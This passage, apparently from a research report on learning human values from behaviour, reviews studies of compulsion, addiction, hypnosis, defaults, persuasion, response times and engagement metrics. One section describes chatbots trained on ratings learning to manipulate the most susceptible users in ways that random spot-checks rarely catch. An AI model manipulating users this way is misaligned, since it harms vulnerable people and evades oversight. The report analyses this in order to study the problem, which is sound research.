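Compulsions are different because the person often knows that the act conflicts with their goals. *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders* reports that many people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) are fully aware that their compulsions have little or nothing to do with any result they want. They often call these compulsions unwanted habits.

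Researchers disagree about whether that description is accurate. On the traditional account, a distressing thought or a feeling of anxiety comes first, and the person washes or checks to get rid of it. The compulsion then serves a current goal, though not the one an observer might guess. On the habit account, a cue such as a tap or a door handle triggers an urge, and the person acts on it regardless of the result. Some supporters of this account add that the distressing thoughts may come later, as an explanation for the behaviour. For example, someone who keeps checking the door might come to believe that burglars are a threat. This would be a case of what Cushman calls rationalisation.

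Claire Gillan and colleagues tested the habit account with the shock task that de Wit's team later used. Participants wore an electrode on each wrist and learned to press the left or right pedal when a signal warned of a shock on that side. The experimenter then disconnected one electrode, which made one pedal useless. After three practice trials with each signal, people with OCD adjusted as well as healthy people. After another 30 trials with each, they pressed the useless pedal more often than healthy people. In a follow-up with 40 practice trials per signal, the OCD group again did worse.

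*Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* explains why researchers interpret this as habit. Pressing the useless pedal takes effort and means keeping an obsolete rule in mind, so it has a cost and no benefit. But the cost is small, and a participant who didn't quite trust the experimenter would have a reason to press whenever

$$p\,C > e$$

where $p$ is the chance they give to a shock, $C$ is how bad the shock would be, and $e$ is the effort of pressing. With invented numbers, a 2 per cent chance of a shock they rate at 100 outweighs an effort of 1. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* makes a similar distinction between people or animals that keep avoiding something because they still fear it and those whose avoidance outlasts the fear. Only avoidance that outlasts the fear looks like a habit.

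De Wit and colleagues' failures to induce habits also make the result harder to interpret. If going from 2 to 33 practice trials doesn't create a habit in healthy students, it isn't clear that 30 extra trials created one in people with OCD. Compulsive people may instead be worse at goal-directed control. *Motivation and value influences in the relative balance of goal-directed and habitual* further complicates the interpretation because it found stronger habit learning in OCD when people were earning money but not when they were trying to avoid losing it.

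Longer training does seem to make avoidance more persistent in rats. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats learned to avoid a shock that followed a tone. The experimenters then played the tone without the shock and prevented the rats from avoiding it, much as therapists expose people with OCD to a trigger and encourage them not to respond. Afterwards, 75 per cent of rats with 20 days of training still avoided the tone, compared with 37 per cent of those with 8 days. This difference did not appear when the treatment lasted longer.

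In *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity*, Teckentrup, Fox and colleagues (2026) had 179 people answer questions on their phones three times a day for six weeks. Each person reported on one compulsion, which was a typical OCD behaviour, binge eating or checking their phone. Time spent on the compulsion was most closely associated with feeling an urge (a standardised coefficient of 0.61, where 0 means no association), and less closely with obsessive thoughts (0.21) and anxiety (0.15). Urges and attempts to resist also predicted more compulsive behaviour five hours later, while obsessive thoughts and anxiety did not.

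This supports the habit account to some extent, but an urge to wash could just as well be a wish for relief. Asking people whether they felt an urge to do something comes close to asking whether they did it. If washing calms someone for ten minutes, questions asked five hours apart would not detect it. The five-hour effect of urges was also small, at 0.09, and only 56 of the 179 participants had a diagnosis.

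Neither account suggests that the washer values forty washes. On the traditional account, each wash shows that they want to stop feeling contaminated, so locking the bathroom would take away something they need at that moment. On the habit account, a wash may show only that they have washed there many times before. An assistant could reasonably treat repeated washing as a sign of distress and offer help with treatment, which would be useful on either account.

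### Drug use as habit or as relief

*Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* similarly presents compulsions and addictions as extreme habits. On this habit account of addiction, a long-time smoker would light up because cues such as the coffee cup and the balcony trigger the habit, whether or not the cigarette was worth having.

The best support for the habit account comes from animals. Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, a review that argues against that account, counts four well-designed experiments in which animals learned one response for a drug and another for food. The animals worked less for the food after the experimenters devalued it, but kept working for the drug after it was devalued. Hogarth doubts that this carries over to people. Rats usually stay goal-directed if they can choose between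 two levers, and they cut back at once when pressing delivers the devalued drug. Human drug users nearly always have alternatives too, and they usually get the drug when they look for it.

Hogarth argues that people take drugs because they expect them to be worth taking, particularly when they feel bad. In the experiments he reviews, smokers chose between earning tobacco and earning chocolate. They chose tobacco less often as soon as they had smoked their fill, read health warnings or taken nicotine in another form. In one experiment, smokers who had just smoked went through a procedure designed to put them in a good or bad mood. Those in a good mood chose tobacco less than before, but those whose mood had worsened chose it more. Reading gloomy statements also made some drinkers choose alcohol more often, chiefly those who said they drank to cope.

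Of 11 devaluation tests with human drug users, Hogarth counts eight against the habit account and three in favour. In all three, the drug users, or the more dependent among them, also understood the task less well, so they may simply have been paying less attention.

The eight tests are less decisive than they seem. Only three offered a drug, and their participants were young adult smokers who were not in treatment. The tests with people seeking treatment used snacks and soft drinks, and those with cocaine users and heavy smokers used unpleasant outcomes such as shocks. The tests show that dependent people can adjust a newly learned response, but not that they can adjust how they use a drug after fifteen years. This difference mattered in *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, where a planning technique broke a habit that people had learned in the laboratory but didn't break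 their smoking habits.

Researchers also still disagree about whether compulsion explains addiction. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024), in *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, argue that a definition of compulsion taken mainly from animal experiments doesn't fit what clinicians see in addicted people. Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, replies that Heinz and colleagues dwell on the differences between addiction and OCD and leave out many of their similarities.

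Some addiction clinics pay patients to abstain, with vouchers or prizes for each drug-free urine sample. Trials of this approach, known as contingency management, have repeatedly found that patients abstain more while the payments last, though the benefit tends to fade afterwards. This fits Hogarth's account, and he reports that larger alternative rewards also reduce drug choices in the laboratory. The effect is hard to explain if cues alone control drug use, although the payments might give patients a reason to avoid the cues. The effect may fade partly because vouchers don't remove the distress that made the drug attractive.

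If Hogarth is right, drug use is better evidence of a person's current goals than the habit account allows, but the goal is often relief. Suppose a drinker values an evening without alcohol at 4 and an evening with it at 3, and that after a family row the value of drinking rises to 6 (the numbers are invented). A Boltzmann chooser with $\beta = 1$ would drink on 27 per cent of calm evenings and 88 per cent of bad ones. With three rows a week, that comes to about 53 per cent of all evenings, and a learner that ignored the rows would infer a slight preference for drinking. A learner that accounted for them would infer that the drinker prefers sober evenings except when upset, and might look for another way to help after a row.

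Hogarth's evidence doesn't establish Becker and Murphy's claim that unhappy addicts would be worse off if someone stopped them. Choosing a drug because one expects relief is goal-directed even if the relief is brief and one feels worse the next day. In Hogarth's account, a bad mood raises the drug's expected value so sharply that it temporarily outweighs the person's own goal of abstaining. A devaluation test can't show whether the person, on reflection, values relief or abstinence more.

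### Gambling that starts with a prescription

Some patients with Parkinson's disease develop compulsive behaviour that is plainly goal-directed but caused by their medication. The disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and in learning from reward. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, which act on the same receptors as dopamine. A minority of patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, overeat or pursue sex in ways that are new for them and can be ruinous. These problems, known as impulse-control disorders, often subside when the doctor lowers the dose or changes the drug.

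A patient who starts gambling after being prescribed a drug may plan carefully, opening an account, borrowing money and hiding the losses from the family. The patient would presumably also stop using a casino that no longer paid out winnings. A devaluation test would therefore probably class the gambling as goal-directed, and a learner would infer that the patient strongly likes it. But the goal appeared with the prescription and may disappear when the prescription ends, and the patient hasn't learned anything new about gambling or changed their mind about money.

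Every desire has a cause in the brain, so having one isn't enough to disqualify a desire. If the same drug led someone to take up painting and they were still glad of it years later, few people would want an assistant to ignore that interest. The stronger reason to discount the gambling is that it conflicts with what the patient wanted before treatment and, in many cases, with what they want again once the dose is lowered. The gambling is therefore weak evidence of their lasting values, past or present, however skilfully they go about it. An assistant that knew when the prescription began could compare behaviour before and after that date, and would have good reason to suggest talking to the doctor before helping to open another betting account.

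## Do acts produced by suggestion, defaults or persuasion express the person's values?

The Parkinson's patients' new goals were an unintended effect of a drug. Hypnotists, employers and advertisers intend to change what people do, so an act they prompt may be better evidence of their aims than of the values of the person who performs it. Hypnosis seems to be the clearest case, because hypnotised people often report that they couldn't resist.

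### Snakes, acid and students who were pretending

In studies by Rowland in 1939 and Young in 1952, hypnotised people reached for dangerous snakes and threw acid at an assistant, while people who were awake were mostly unwilling to. Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, repeated Young's procedure at the University of Sydney with better controls.

The hypnotist asked participants to do three things that looked dangerous. The first was to pick up a red-bellied black snake, one of the most venomous in Australia, but an invisible sheet of glass stopped their hands. The second was to take a coin out of concentrated nitric acid with their bare fingers and wash immediately. The third was to throw the acid in an assistant's face, after the experimenter had secretly replaced it with a harmless coloured liquid.

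Orne and Evans tested six people who could be deeply hypnotised and six who did not respond to hypnosis at all. They asked the second group to pretend to be hypnotised and fool the hypnotist. He didn't know who was pretending, so he put the same pressure on both groups. Other participants took part awake.

| Participants | What the experimenter's manner conveyed | What they attempted |
|---|---|---|
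| Six hypnotised people | That they would comply | Five attempted everything; a harmless lizard upset the sixth, who stopped |
| The same five people, awake the next day | That they might well refuse | Two attempted the snake and the throwing; another took out the coin |
| Six people pretending to be hypnotised | That they would comply | All six attempted everything |
| Six people awake | That they would comply | Five attempted both acid tasks, but two of these refused the snake |
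| Six other people awake | That they would refuse | Three attempted the snake, and one of the six attempted the acid tasks |

The people who were pretending to be hypnotised did the same things, so hypnosis wasn't needed to produce these acts. The experimenter's expectations seem to have mattered more, although the groups were very small. The hypnotised participants may not have been pretending, since two people can do the same thing for different reasons. Orne and Evans draw no conclusion about whether hypnosis can make people do harm, because their participants did not think they were doing any. Nearly everyone who complied said they had felt safe because they believed responsible scientists would not let anybody get hurt. Some assumed the snake had no venom left, and one thought the assistant was an illusion created with mirrors.

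A learner that saw participants throw the acid and inferred that they wanted to injure the assistant would be badly wrong. But a learner that knew what the participants believed could have inferred from the act that they wanted to cooperate and trusted the experimenters. It would have missed both if it had discarded the act as the hypnotist's doing.

Orne (1972), in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?*, points out that no result could settle the old debate about hypnosis as it is usually framed. Believers in the power of hypnosis can explain a refusal by saying that the trance was too shallow, and sceptics can explain compliance by saying that the person secretly wanted to comply. Armstrong and Mindermann's hand-washer example raises the same difficulty, because the same behaviour is consistent with both a strong wish and a planner that ignores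 wishes.

Orne rejects the popular belief that hypnosis gives one person a unique power over another. He retells a story about a hypnotised patient at the Salpêtrière hospital who performed for an audience of judges and magistrates. She willingly stabbed people with rubber daggers and gave them powdered sugar as poison. After the audience left, students suggested that she was alone and would undress, and she woke up immediately. Orne takes this to mean that at some level she had known the crimes were pretend. Experiments on whether people can resist suggestions have had conflicting results. Young found that people could resist a suggestion they had chosen beforehand, Wells found that they could not, and Watkins described a woman who failed to resist even when offered money. Orne thinks the experimenters' expectations probably explain the contradictions.

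### Acts that feel involuntary but have a purpose

Hypnotised people who say that their arm rose by itself are usually sincere. In one experiment, researchers measured skin conductance while people described their experience of hypnosis. The measurements suggested that the responsive participants were mostly telling the truth and that people asked to fake being hypnotised were not.

Dienes, Lush and colleagues (2020), in *Phenomenological control as cold control*, explain how someone can sincerely report that raising their arm was involuntary: they intended to raise it but were not aware of intending to. *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* illustrates the idea with a suggestion to hear a mosquito. The person intends to imagine a mosquito buzzing but has no thought about that intention, so they don't know they are imagining it, and the buzzing seems to come from outside.

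Dienes and colleagues treat hypnosis as one use of phenomenological control, a more general ability that people use to create experiences that suit their goals, including in many situations unrelated to hypnosis. One sign that goals are involved is that responses, unlike reflexes, tend to stop when they no longer fit the situation. In an experiment by Spanos and colleagues, hypnotised people received a suggestion to cough whenever they heard the word "experiment". They did not cough when the researchers' accomplices stopped them on campus and used the word.

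Psychologists still disagree about this theory. Some think that hypnosis changes how people control their actions, making the actions more automatic, and there is evidence that people sometimes keep responding while trying to resist. But even if the theory is wrong about hypnosis, a value learner needs its distinction between whether an act feels involuntary and whether it has a purpose. The feeling depends on how well the person keeps track of their own intentions. An act has a purpose if the person would stop doing it once it no longer achieved anything they wanted, which is what outcome devaluation tests.

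A person's sense of control over an act doesn't always match how the act was produced or whether it serves their goal. *Voluntary and involuntary motor behaviours in the varieties of religious experience* describes movements that use the brain's pathway for voluntary action although the person is not aware of intending to move. Nineteenth-century spiritualists believed that a spirit produced them. Conversely, the professor who walked to the closed door of his office building presumably felt in control of his legs the whole way, although the walk could no longer get him inside.

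A system that asked "Did you mean to do that?" would measure the person's feeling of having intended the act. It would wrongly discard some purposeful acts and keep some that had no purpose, probably more often for some people than for others. Lush and Dienes (2019), in *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, suggest that experienced meditators have unusually good access to their own intentions and that highly hypnotisable people have unusually poor access.

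Showing that someone acted for a purpose doesn't show that they value the act itself. Someone who raises an arm for a hypnotist probably wants the session to go well and doesn't care about raising the arm. An assistant that kept prompting them to raise it at home would have inferred the wrong preference.

### A pension plan that people join by doing nothing

Defaults influence people without any command, and often without anyone noticing. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company whose employees originally had to sign up for its pension savings plan. From April 1998, the company enrolled new recruits automatically unless they declined. Among employees who had been there for 3 to 15 months, 37 per cent took part under the old system and 86 per cent under the new one.

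The default also affected how much people saved. The company set automatic members' contributions at 3 per cent of pay, and 76 per cent of members hired under the new system contributed exactly that. Among members hired earlier, only about 10 per cent had chosen that rate, and three-quarters contributed 6 per cent or more. Madrian and Shea calculate that about 12 per cent of the new recruits would have joined anyway at some other rate. So automatic enrolment drew some people into saving and led others to save at a rate they would not have picked.

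A learner that treated each choice as a preference would conclude that the company had started hiring people who liked pensions much more. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, propose a better way to interpret such data. Like Bernheim and Rangel, they separate the options from the "frame", meaning the circumstances of the choice, such as the default. They call people "consistent" if they would choose the same thing under every frame, and assume that these people get what they prefer. People whose choice depends on the frame do not reveal a preference.

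Suppose that 70 per cent of employees at a firm are in the plan when they have to opt out, and 30 per cent when they have to opt in. Nobody observes the same employee under both systems. But the 30 per cent who sign up under opt-in have gone against the default, so they would presumably also stay in if the firm enrolled them. Similarly, the 30 per cent who leave under opt-out would presumably not sign up. The remaining 40 per cent do whatever the default is. The share of consistent employees who prefer to be in the plan is

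$$\frac{Y_{\text{in}}}{Y_{\text{in}} + (1 - Y_{\text{out}})} = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.3} = 50\%$$

where $Y_{\text{in}}$ and $Y_{\text{out}}$ are the shares enrolled under opt-in and opt-out.

The calculation requires the employees under the two systems to be alike, as they would be if the firm had assigned them at random. It also requires that there be no "defiers", people who enrol if they have to sign up but opt out if they are enrolled automatically. A few people may well behave this way because they dislike having decisions made for them. If 70 per cent of the employees followed every default and the other 30 per cent defied every default, enrolment would again be 70 per cent under opt-out and 30 per cent under opt-in, but the 50 per cent figure would not describe anyone, because nobody would choose consistently. Goldin and Reck show that even when defiers are possible, the method still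 gives useful limits for many other pairs of figures, but when the two figures add up to 100 per cent, as here, the data are compatible with any preferences at all.

Even without defiers, we cannot tell from the choices what the 40 per cent who switch would prefer. The share of the workforce that wants the plan could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if all the switchers would rather be out, to 70 per cent, if they would all rather be in. For the same reason, a learner can infer only that the probability that someone enrolled under opt-out wants the plan is between 43 and 100 per cent, because 30 of every 70 members are known to want it and the other 40 are switchers. By contrast, someone who has opted out almost certainly does not want it.

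One way to narrow the range is to look at what else is known about people. Suppose half the firm's employees expect to stay for years and half expect to leave soon, with these invented figures:

| Employees | Enrolled under opt-out | Enrolled under opt-in | Switchers | Consistent employees who prefer the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect to stay | 90% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Expect to leave | 50% | 20% | 30% | 29% |
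| All | 70% | 30% | 40% | 50% |

Most of the switchers expect to stay. If switchers who expect to stay have the same preferences as consistent employees who expect to stay, and the same holds for those who expect to leave, about 61 per cent of all switchers would prefer the plan, compared with 50 per cent of the consistent employees. This assumption could be wrong, because people may follow the default precisely because they care less than their colleagues do. Goldin and Reck also suggest varying how easily the default sways people, for example by asking some to memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. If this makes more people follow the default without changing what they prefer, comparing the groups shows the preferences of those who followed it only because they were distracted.

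Goldin and Reck applied their methods to real pension data and found that a sizeable majority of consistent employees preferred to enrol, and that employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolment. Under plausible assumptions, most of the workforce wanted to be in the plan. A rough calculation with Madrian and Shea's figures agrees for the consistent employees, of whom 37 out of every 51, or about 73 per cent, preferred to join, but almost half of all employees were switchers.

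The switchers may have no preference between contributing 3 and 4 per cent, much as Infante and colleagues doubt that there is a true price for the mug. It is less convincing to say that they have no preference about joining at all, because employees can have clear views about whether they want money in old age and still never get round to filling in the form.

Consistent choices don't prove a preference either. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method fails when people make the same mistake under every frame. A smoker who buys cigarettes no matter where the shop displays them would count as consistent, and so as preferring to smoke, because the method corrects for the influence of the display but not for the craving.

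### When the learner can change what people want

As Goldin and Reck define them, defaults change what people choose but not their preferences. An AI system that talks to someone every day may change the preferences themselves. In several experiments, people wrote short texts with an AI writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of an issue, and their opinions afterwards shifted towards that side.

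Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that this kind of influence is unavoidable and that designers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to abstract values, and as partly built through interaction with other people and tools. In one of their examples, YouTube's recommendations turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. They also point out that asking people what they want can change the answer. People view a medical treatment more favourably when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by its death rate, even though the odds are the same.

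If a learner can change a person's reward function, its designer has to decide which version the learner should serve. Suppose an assistant plans someone's evenings for two months. At present the person would rate a month of books at 5 and a month of videos at 3. After a month of videos, their tastes would change, and they would rate books at 2 and videos at 9. The assistant could add up the ratings in at least two ways:

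$$\sum_t r_{0}(a_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t r_{t}(a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is what the person does in month $t$, $r_0$ is their original reward function and $r_t$ is their reward function in month $t$. It could also judge both months by the tastes the person ends up with.

| Whose tastes count | Two months of books | Two months of videos |
|---|---|---|
| The person's original tastes | 10 | 6 |
| The tastes they have in each month | 10 | 12 |
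| The tastes they have at the end | 10 | 18 |

An assistant that served either of the later versions would have a reason to turn the person into someone who loves videos, and the person would then sincerely say that the assistant was doing well. An assistant that served the original tastes would not have that reason. But if the videos were replaced by violin lessons with the same numbers, it would advise against the lessons because the first month is unpleasant, even though the person might be grateful for them ever after. Since the ratings are identical in the two cases, they can't explain why the violin is a better influence than the videos.

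A more cautious rule would let the assistant change someone's tastes only if every version of the person rated the new plan higher. That protects the reader from the videos, but it also rules out the violin and many other worthwhile changes, including much of what schools do. Kanwal and Tran note that people have long regarded some shaping of preferences as legitimate, such as moral education and public health campaigns against smoking. They would judge an AI system by whether people's values develop in a way that is coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection, and whether people become more capable as a result. Applying those conditions still requires a way to tell manipulation from help in a particular case.

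A system can learn to manipulate people without having a plan to change them. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to get high ratings, and users normally rate it 6 out of 10. If it encouraged everyone's worst ideas, 5 users in 100 would rate it 10 and the rest would rate it 4, lowering the average to 4.3. But if it could identify those five from their conversations and encourage only them, the average would rise to 6.2. Training for ratings therefore rewards manipulation of the people most open to it. Researchers have observed this in language models trained on ratings from simulated users. It is also hard to detect, because someone who read 20 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of the bad ones.

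### Tests for an induced act

To check whether an induced act expresses the person's values, one can ask whether they would have done it without the prompt, whether they would approve once they learned how the influence worked, or whether it worked by giving them reasons. The answers below are guesses about typical cases.

| Induced act | Done without the prompt? | Approval on learning of the influence? | Worked through reasons? |
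|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a pill after a reminder one had set up | Probably not | Yes | Hardly |
| Staying in a pension plan out of inertia | Often not | Often | No |
| Taking on the opinion of a slanted writing assistant | Probably not | Probably not | Mostly not |
| Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument | No | Yes | Yes |

The easiest test to run is whether the person would have acted the same way without the prompt, since a system can withhold prompts at random and compare the results. Goldin and Reck do essentially this with defaults. The test is most useful for working out how much a prompt contributed, but it is a poor guide to whose values an act expresses. Everything in the table fails it, including the good argument, and a person who always passed it could never learn from anyone.

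The reasons test separates the good argument from the slanted assistant, but it is too strict about the pill reminder, which works by catching the person's attention at the right moment. The person set it up for that purpose. The test is also harder to apply than it seems. Madrian and Shea found that many employees kept the company's default partly because they took it as investment advice. Those employees did respond to a reason, which was that the company probably knew more about pensions than they did. If the company had chosen the 3 per cent default for administrative convenience, that reason was a bad one, and the employees might be annoyed to find out.

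Approval gives the most sensible answers in the table, and a system can check for it by telling people what it did and asking whether they approve. But the influence may have produced that approval, as it can any endorsement. The person who now loves videos, for example, may be delighted to learn how it happened. Asking people beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept avoids this problem, but it gives their earlier self the final say.

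The tests can also give conflicting results for a single act. Imagine a charity's chatbot that has learned which arguments work on which people. It tells a woman three relevant facts about malaria, chosen because people like her tend to give after hearing them, and she donates £50. She wouldn't have donated otherwise. She gave for good reasons, and when she learns how the chatbot chose the facts, she still thinks the money was well spent but resents how it persuaded her.

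Her reaction suggests that we should consider the act and the influence separately. The donation is reasonable evidence that she cares about people with malaria, because the arguments were true and she stands by her response to them. It is no evidence that she wants more messages like this one, but a learner that recorded only that the message led to a donation would send her more of them.

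## Can a learning system tell automatic behaviour from deliberate choice?

The charity's chatbot records only which messages the donor read, how quickly she replied and that she gave £50. It has no record of what she thought of its methods.

Kleinberg and colleagues call this an "inversion problem", in which designers want to know a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion, but have data only on the behaviour it helped to produce. They compare such designers to a submarine commander who wants to know what is outside but can measure only how long an echo takes to return. An echo after two seconds means an object about a kilometre and a half away, but the commander can work this out only because physicists know how fast sound travels in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity, which more echoes would not reveal.

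Predicting behaviour more accurately does not help a system tell automatic behaviour from deliberate choice. Research suggests that radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A system that perfectly predicted what a radiologist would say about each x-ray would reproduce the mistakes caused by tiredness along with the expertise. To separate them, its designers would need to know how long the radiologist had been working, and Kleinberg and colleagues believe that developers typically don't collect this information.

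### Comparing signals and asking a few people

Kleinberg and colleagues' first proposal is to compare signals that differ in how automatic they are. People often click on a headline without thinking, but reading to the end or writing a comment usually takes more deliberation. If a celebrity story and a science story get the same number of clicks but far fewer people finish the celebrity story, its clicks are probably a poor guide to what people want. When the signals agree, the learner can more safely rely on the plentiful ones, such as clicks.

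Even the less automatic signals are partly automatic, so giving them more weight would not be enough. Suppose psychologists rate clicks at 8 on a scale of automaticity and comments at 4, and that clicks favour posts by people of the user's own race by 20 percentage points and comments by 12. (The numbers are invented, though an audit of Facebook found a bias of this kind.) A designer who wants to know what a fully deliberate user would choose has to extrapolate to 0, where there are no data. If the bias falls by the same amount with each step, 4 points remain, but if it falls by the same proportion, about 7 do. Choosing between these estimates requires a psychological theory, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that most such theories predict the direction of an effect but not its size.

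Deliberate acts can also mislead, as the compulsive checker's do. People write long, careful replies to posts that make them furious.

The second proposal is to survey a small number of people about what they want, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply the result to everyone else. A survey might find that 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of crisps a week, while 18-year-old athletes mind much less. The pantry could then treat an empty bag differently in the two households without asking either. This works only if the survey covers enough people of each kind and the relationship between behaviour and regret stays the same. It would also be wrong about a 50-year-old who was happy eating crisps.

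Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no formal technique that fully combined psychology with machine learning in this way, but they argue that a partial correction can still be useful, as it was for search engines. Researchers confirmed by tracking eye movements that people click on the top result partly because they look at it first. Suppose everyone sees the first result and 30 per cent click on it, while half see the second and 20 per cent of all users click on it. Then 40 per cent of those who see the second result click on it, so it does better than the first among people who see it. Search engines improved their rankings with corrections of this kind, without knowing much else about what users were thinking.

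### What a fast choice means

Response time is an attractive extra signal because a system can record it without asking the person anything. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product they see. The skips alone reveal little about which products customers almost bought. But people tend to skip quickly when they clearly don't want something and slowly when they are tempted.

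The paper relies on a drift-diffusion model, in which a person choosing between two options gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold in favour of one of them. The probability of choosing the first option and the average decision time are

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2au}}, \qquad E[t] = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

Here $u$ is how much more the person values the first option than the second, and $a$ is the threshold, which is higher for more cautious people. The function $\tanh$ rises from 0 towards 1 as $au$ grows. Decision time excludes the time it takes to see the options. The first formula is the Boltzmann model for two options, with $2a$ in place of $\beta$.

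With $a = 1$, the model gives these results:

| Strength of preference ($u$) | Chooses the preferred option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

A learner that saw only twenty choices could hardly distinguish the last two people, because both would probably choose the same option every time. But one takes twice as long as the other. The two formulas also imply that

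$$\frac{u}{a} = \frac{E[c]}{E[t]}$$

where $c$ is 1 when the person picks the first option and −1 when they pick the second. A learner can therefore estimate the strength of a preference by dividing the average choice by the average time. In simulations based on three sets of real data, learners that used response times made significantly fewer errors in identifying a person's favourite option. The times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak.

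Habits are a problem for this method because they are fast too. Suppose a man orders dinner through an app most evenings, choosing between pizza and curry. At first he picks pizza 73 per cent of the time and takes 0.92 seconds on average, so the learner estimates his preference at 0.46/0.92, or 0.5. A year later he picks pizza 99 per cent of the time and takes 0.4 seconds, which gives 0.98/0.4, or about 2.5. His preference for pizza over curry may have grown fivefold, or it may be unchanged and he has just got used to tapping the same button. The drift-diffusion model fits both years well, so the fit gives no sign that habit could explain the change.

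Other observations would help to distinguish them:

| What changes | If he strongly prefers pizza | If he has a habit |
|---|---|---|
| He learns that the pizzeria now uses worse cheese | He hesitates or switches to curry | He keeps tapping pizza for a while |
| The app swaps the two buttons | He finds the pizza button and still orders pizza | He sometimes orders curry by mistake |
| He chooses from a paper menu in another town | He quickly picks pizza again | He takes longer and picks curry about a quarter of the time |

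The new cheese is an everyday version of outcome devaluation. The other two changes remove the cue without changing the food, as moving to a meeting room did in the popcorn experiment. A learner with a long enough record could also check whether his choices sped up gradually as he repeated them, or suddenly after an especially good pizza.

### The user who keeps scrolling

Social media companies often treat time spent on their service as a sign that people like it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, who later co-wrote *The Inversion Problem*, work out when this goes wrong. They model someone who looks at one post or video after another, and assume that the platform sincerely wants to make this person happy but can see only how long each session lasts.

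The user's deliberate system 2 decides whether to open the app. Each item is worth $v$ to system 2 but takes time that would be worth $W$ if spent on something else. After each item, system 2 is still interested with probability $q$. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also has a probability $p$, called "moreishness", of appealing to the impulsive system 1. If it does, the user automatically goes on to the next item. The user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1.

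A session therefore has two phases. In the first, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, the user gains $v - W$ from each item. In the second, which lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average, the user would rather stop and loses $W$ on each. The expected length $T$ and the expected value $S$ to system 2 are

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $E[S]$ is negative, system 2 foresees this and doesn't open the app. The table uses $v = 3$ and $W = 1$.

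| Chance of staying interested ($q$) | Moreishness ($p$) | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Two of these users view ten items per session, but one gets four times as much value from the session as the other. A platform that measured only session length would treat them alike.

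If the platform gradually made its content more moreish, sessions would grow from 5 items to 14, and the platform would take this as a sign of success until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness changes, sessions are longest exactly when the user gains nothing from the visit. If more moreish content is also more enjoyable, some increase in moreishness can benefit the user, but a platform that maximises time will still increase it too far.

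Sessions can be longer because the content is worse, not just because of System 1. For example, someone may have to watch a long series of instructional videos to learn what one short video could have taught them. A learner that filtered out every automatic act would still misread that user. However, Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising time comes close to maximising value when nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything is about equally worthwhile.

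Their model also suggests two ways to find out which kind of content a platform has. The first is to survey people after sessions of different lengths. If interest tends to last longer than the pull of system 1 ($q > p$) and items are worth more than twice the time they take ($v > 2W$), longer sessions always go with greater satisfaction. If the pull tends to last longer ($p > q$), satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer. The second is to count visitors. A change that lengthens sessions but reduces the number of people who open the app has probably made the content more moreish without making it better.

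These results assume simplified users whose tastes never change and who correctly foresee how much time they will waste. The second assumption matters a great deal because it makes opening the app a deliberate act. Teckentrup and colleagues included phone checking among the compulsions they studied, and someone who opens an app forty times a day without thinking has not decided each time that the visit is worthwhile.

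### Anchoring on one button

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) use a signal they trust, which they call an anchor, to interpret other signals. Their anchor on Twitter was the "See less often" button on notifications. They assumed that nobody presses it on something they value.

The method treats whether a user values a notification as a hidden variable $V$, equal to 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Let $A = 1$ mean that the user pressed the button, and let $B$ be some other behaviour, such as replying. Since only people who don't value a notification press the button, the share of notifications with behaviour $B$ that people did not value is

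$$P(V=0 \mid B) = \frac{P(A=1 \mid B)}{P(A=1 \mid V=0, B)}$$

Suppose people press the button on 10 per cent of the notifications they don't value. If they press it on 4 per cent of the notifications they click on and 1 per cent of those they reply to, then they didn't value 40 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. A reply is therefore better evidence of value than a click.

The numerator can be counted, but the denominator has to be estimated because it depends on the hidden variable. Milli and colleagues estimated it roughly by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with those an algorithm had selected. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the selected ones, and that people who valued a notification behaved the same way whichever group it came from. They also assumed that the button means the same thing whatever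 else the user has done.

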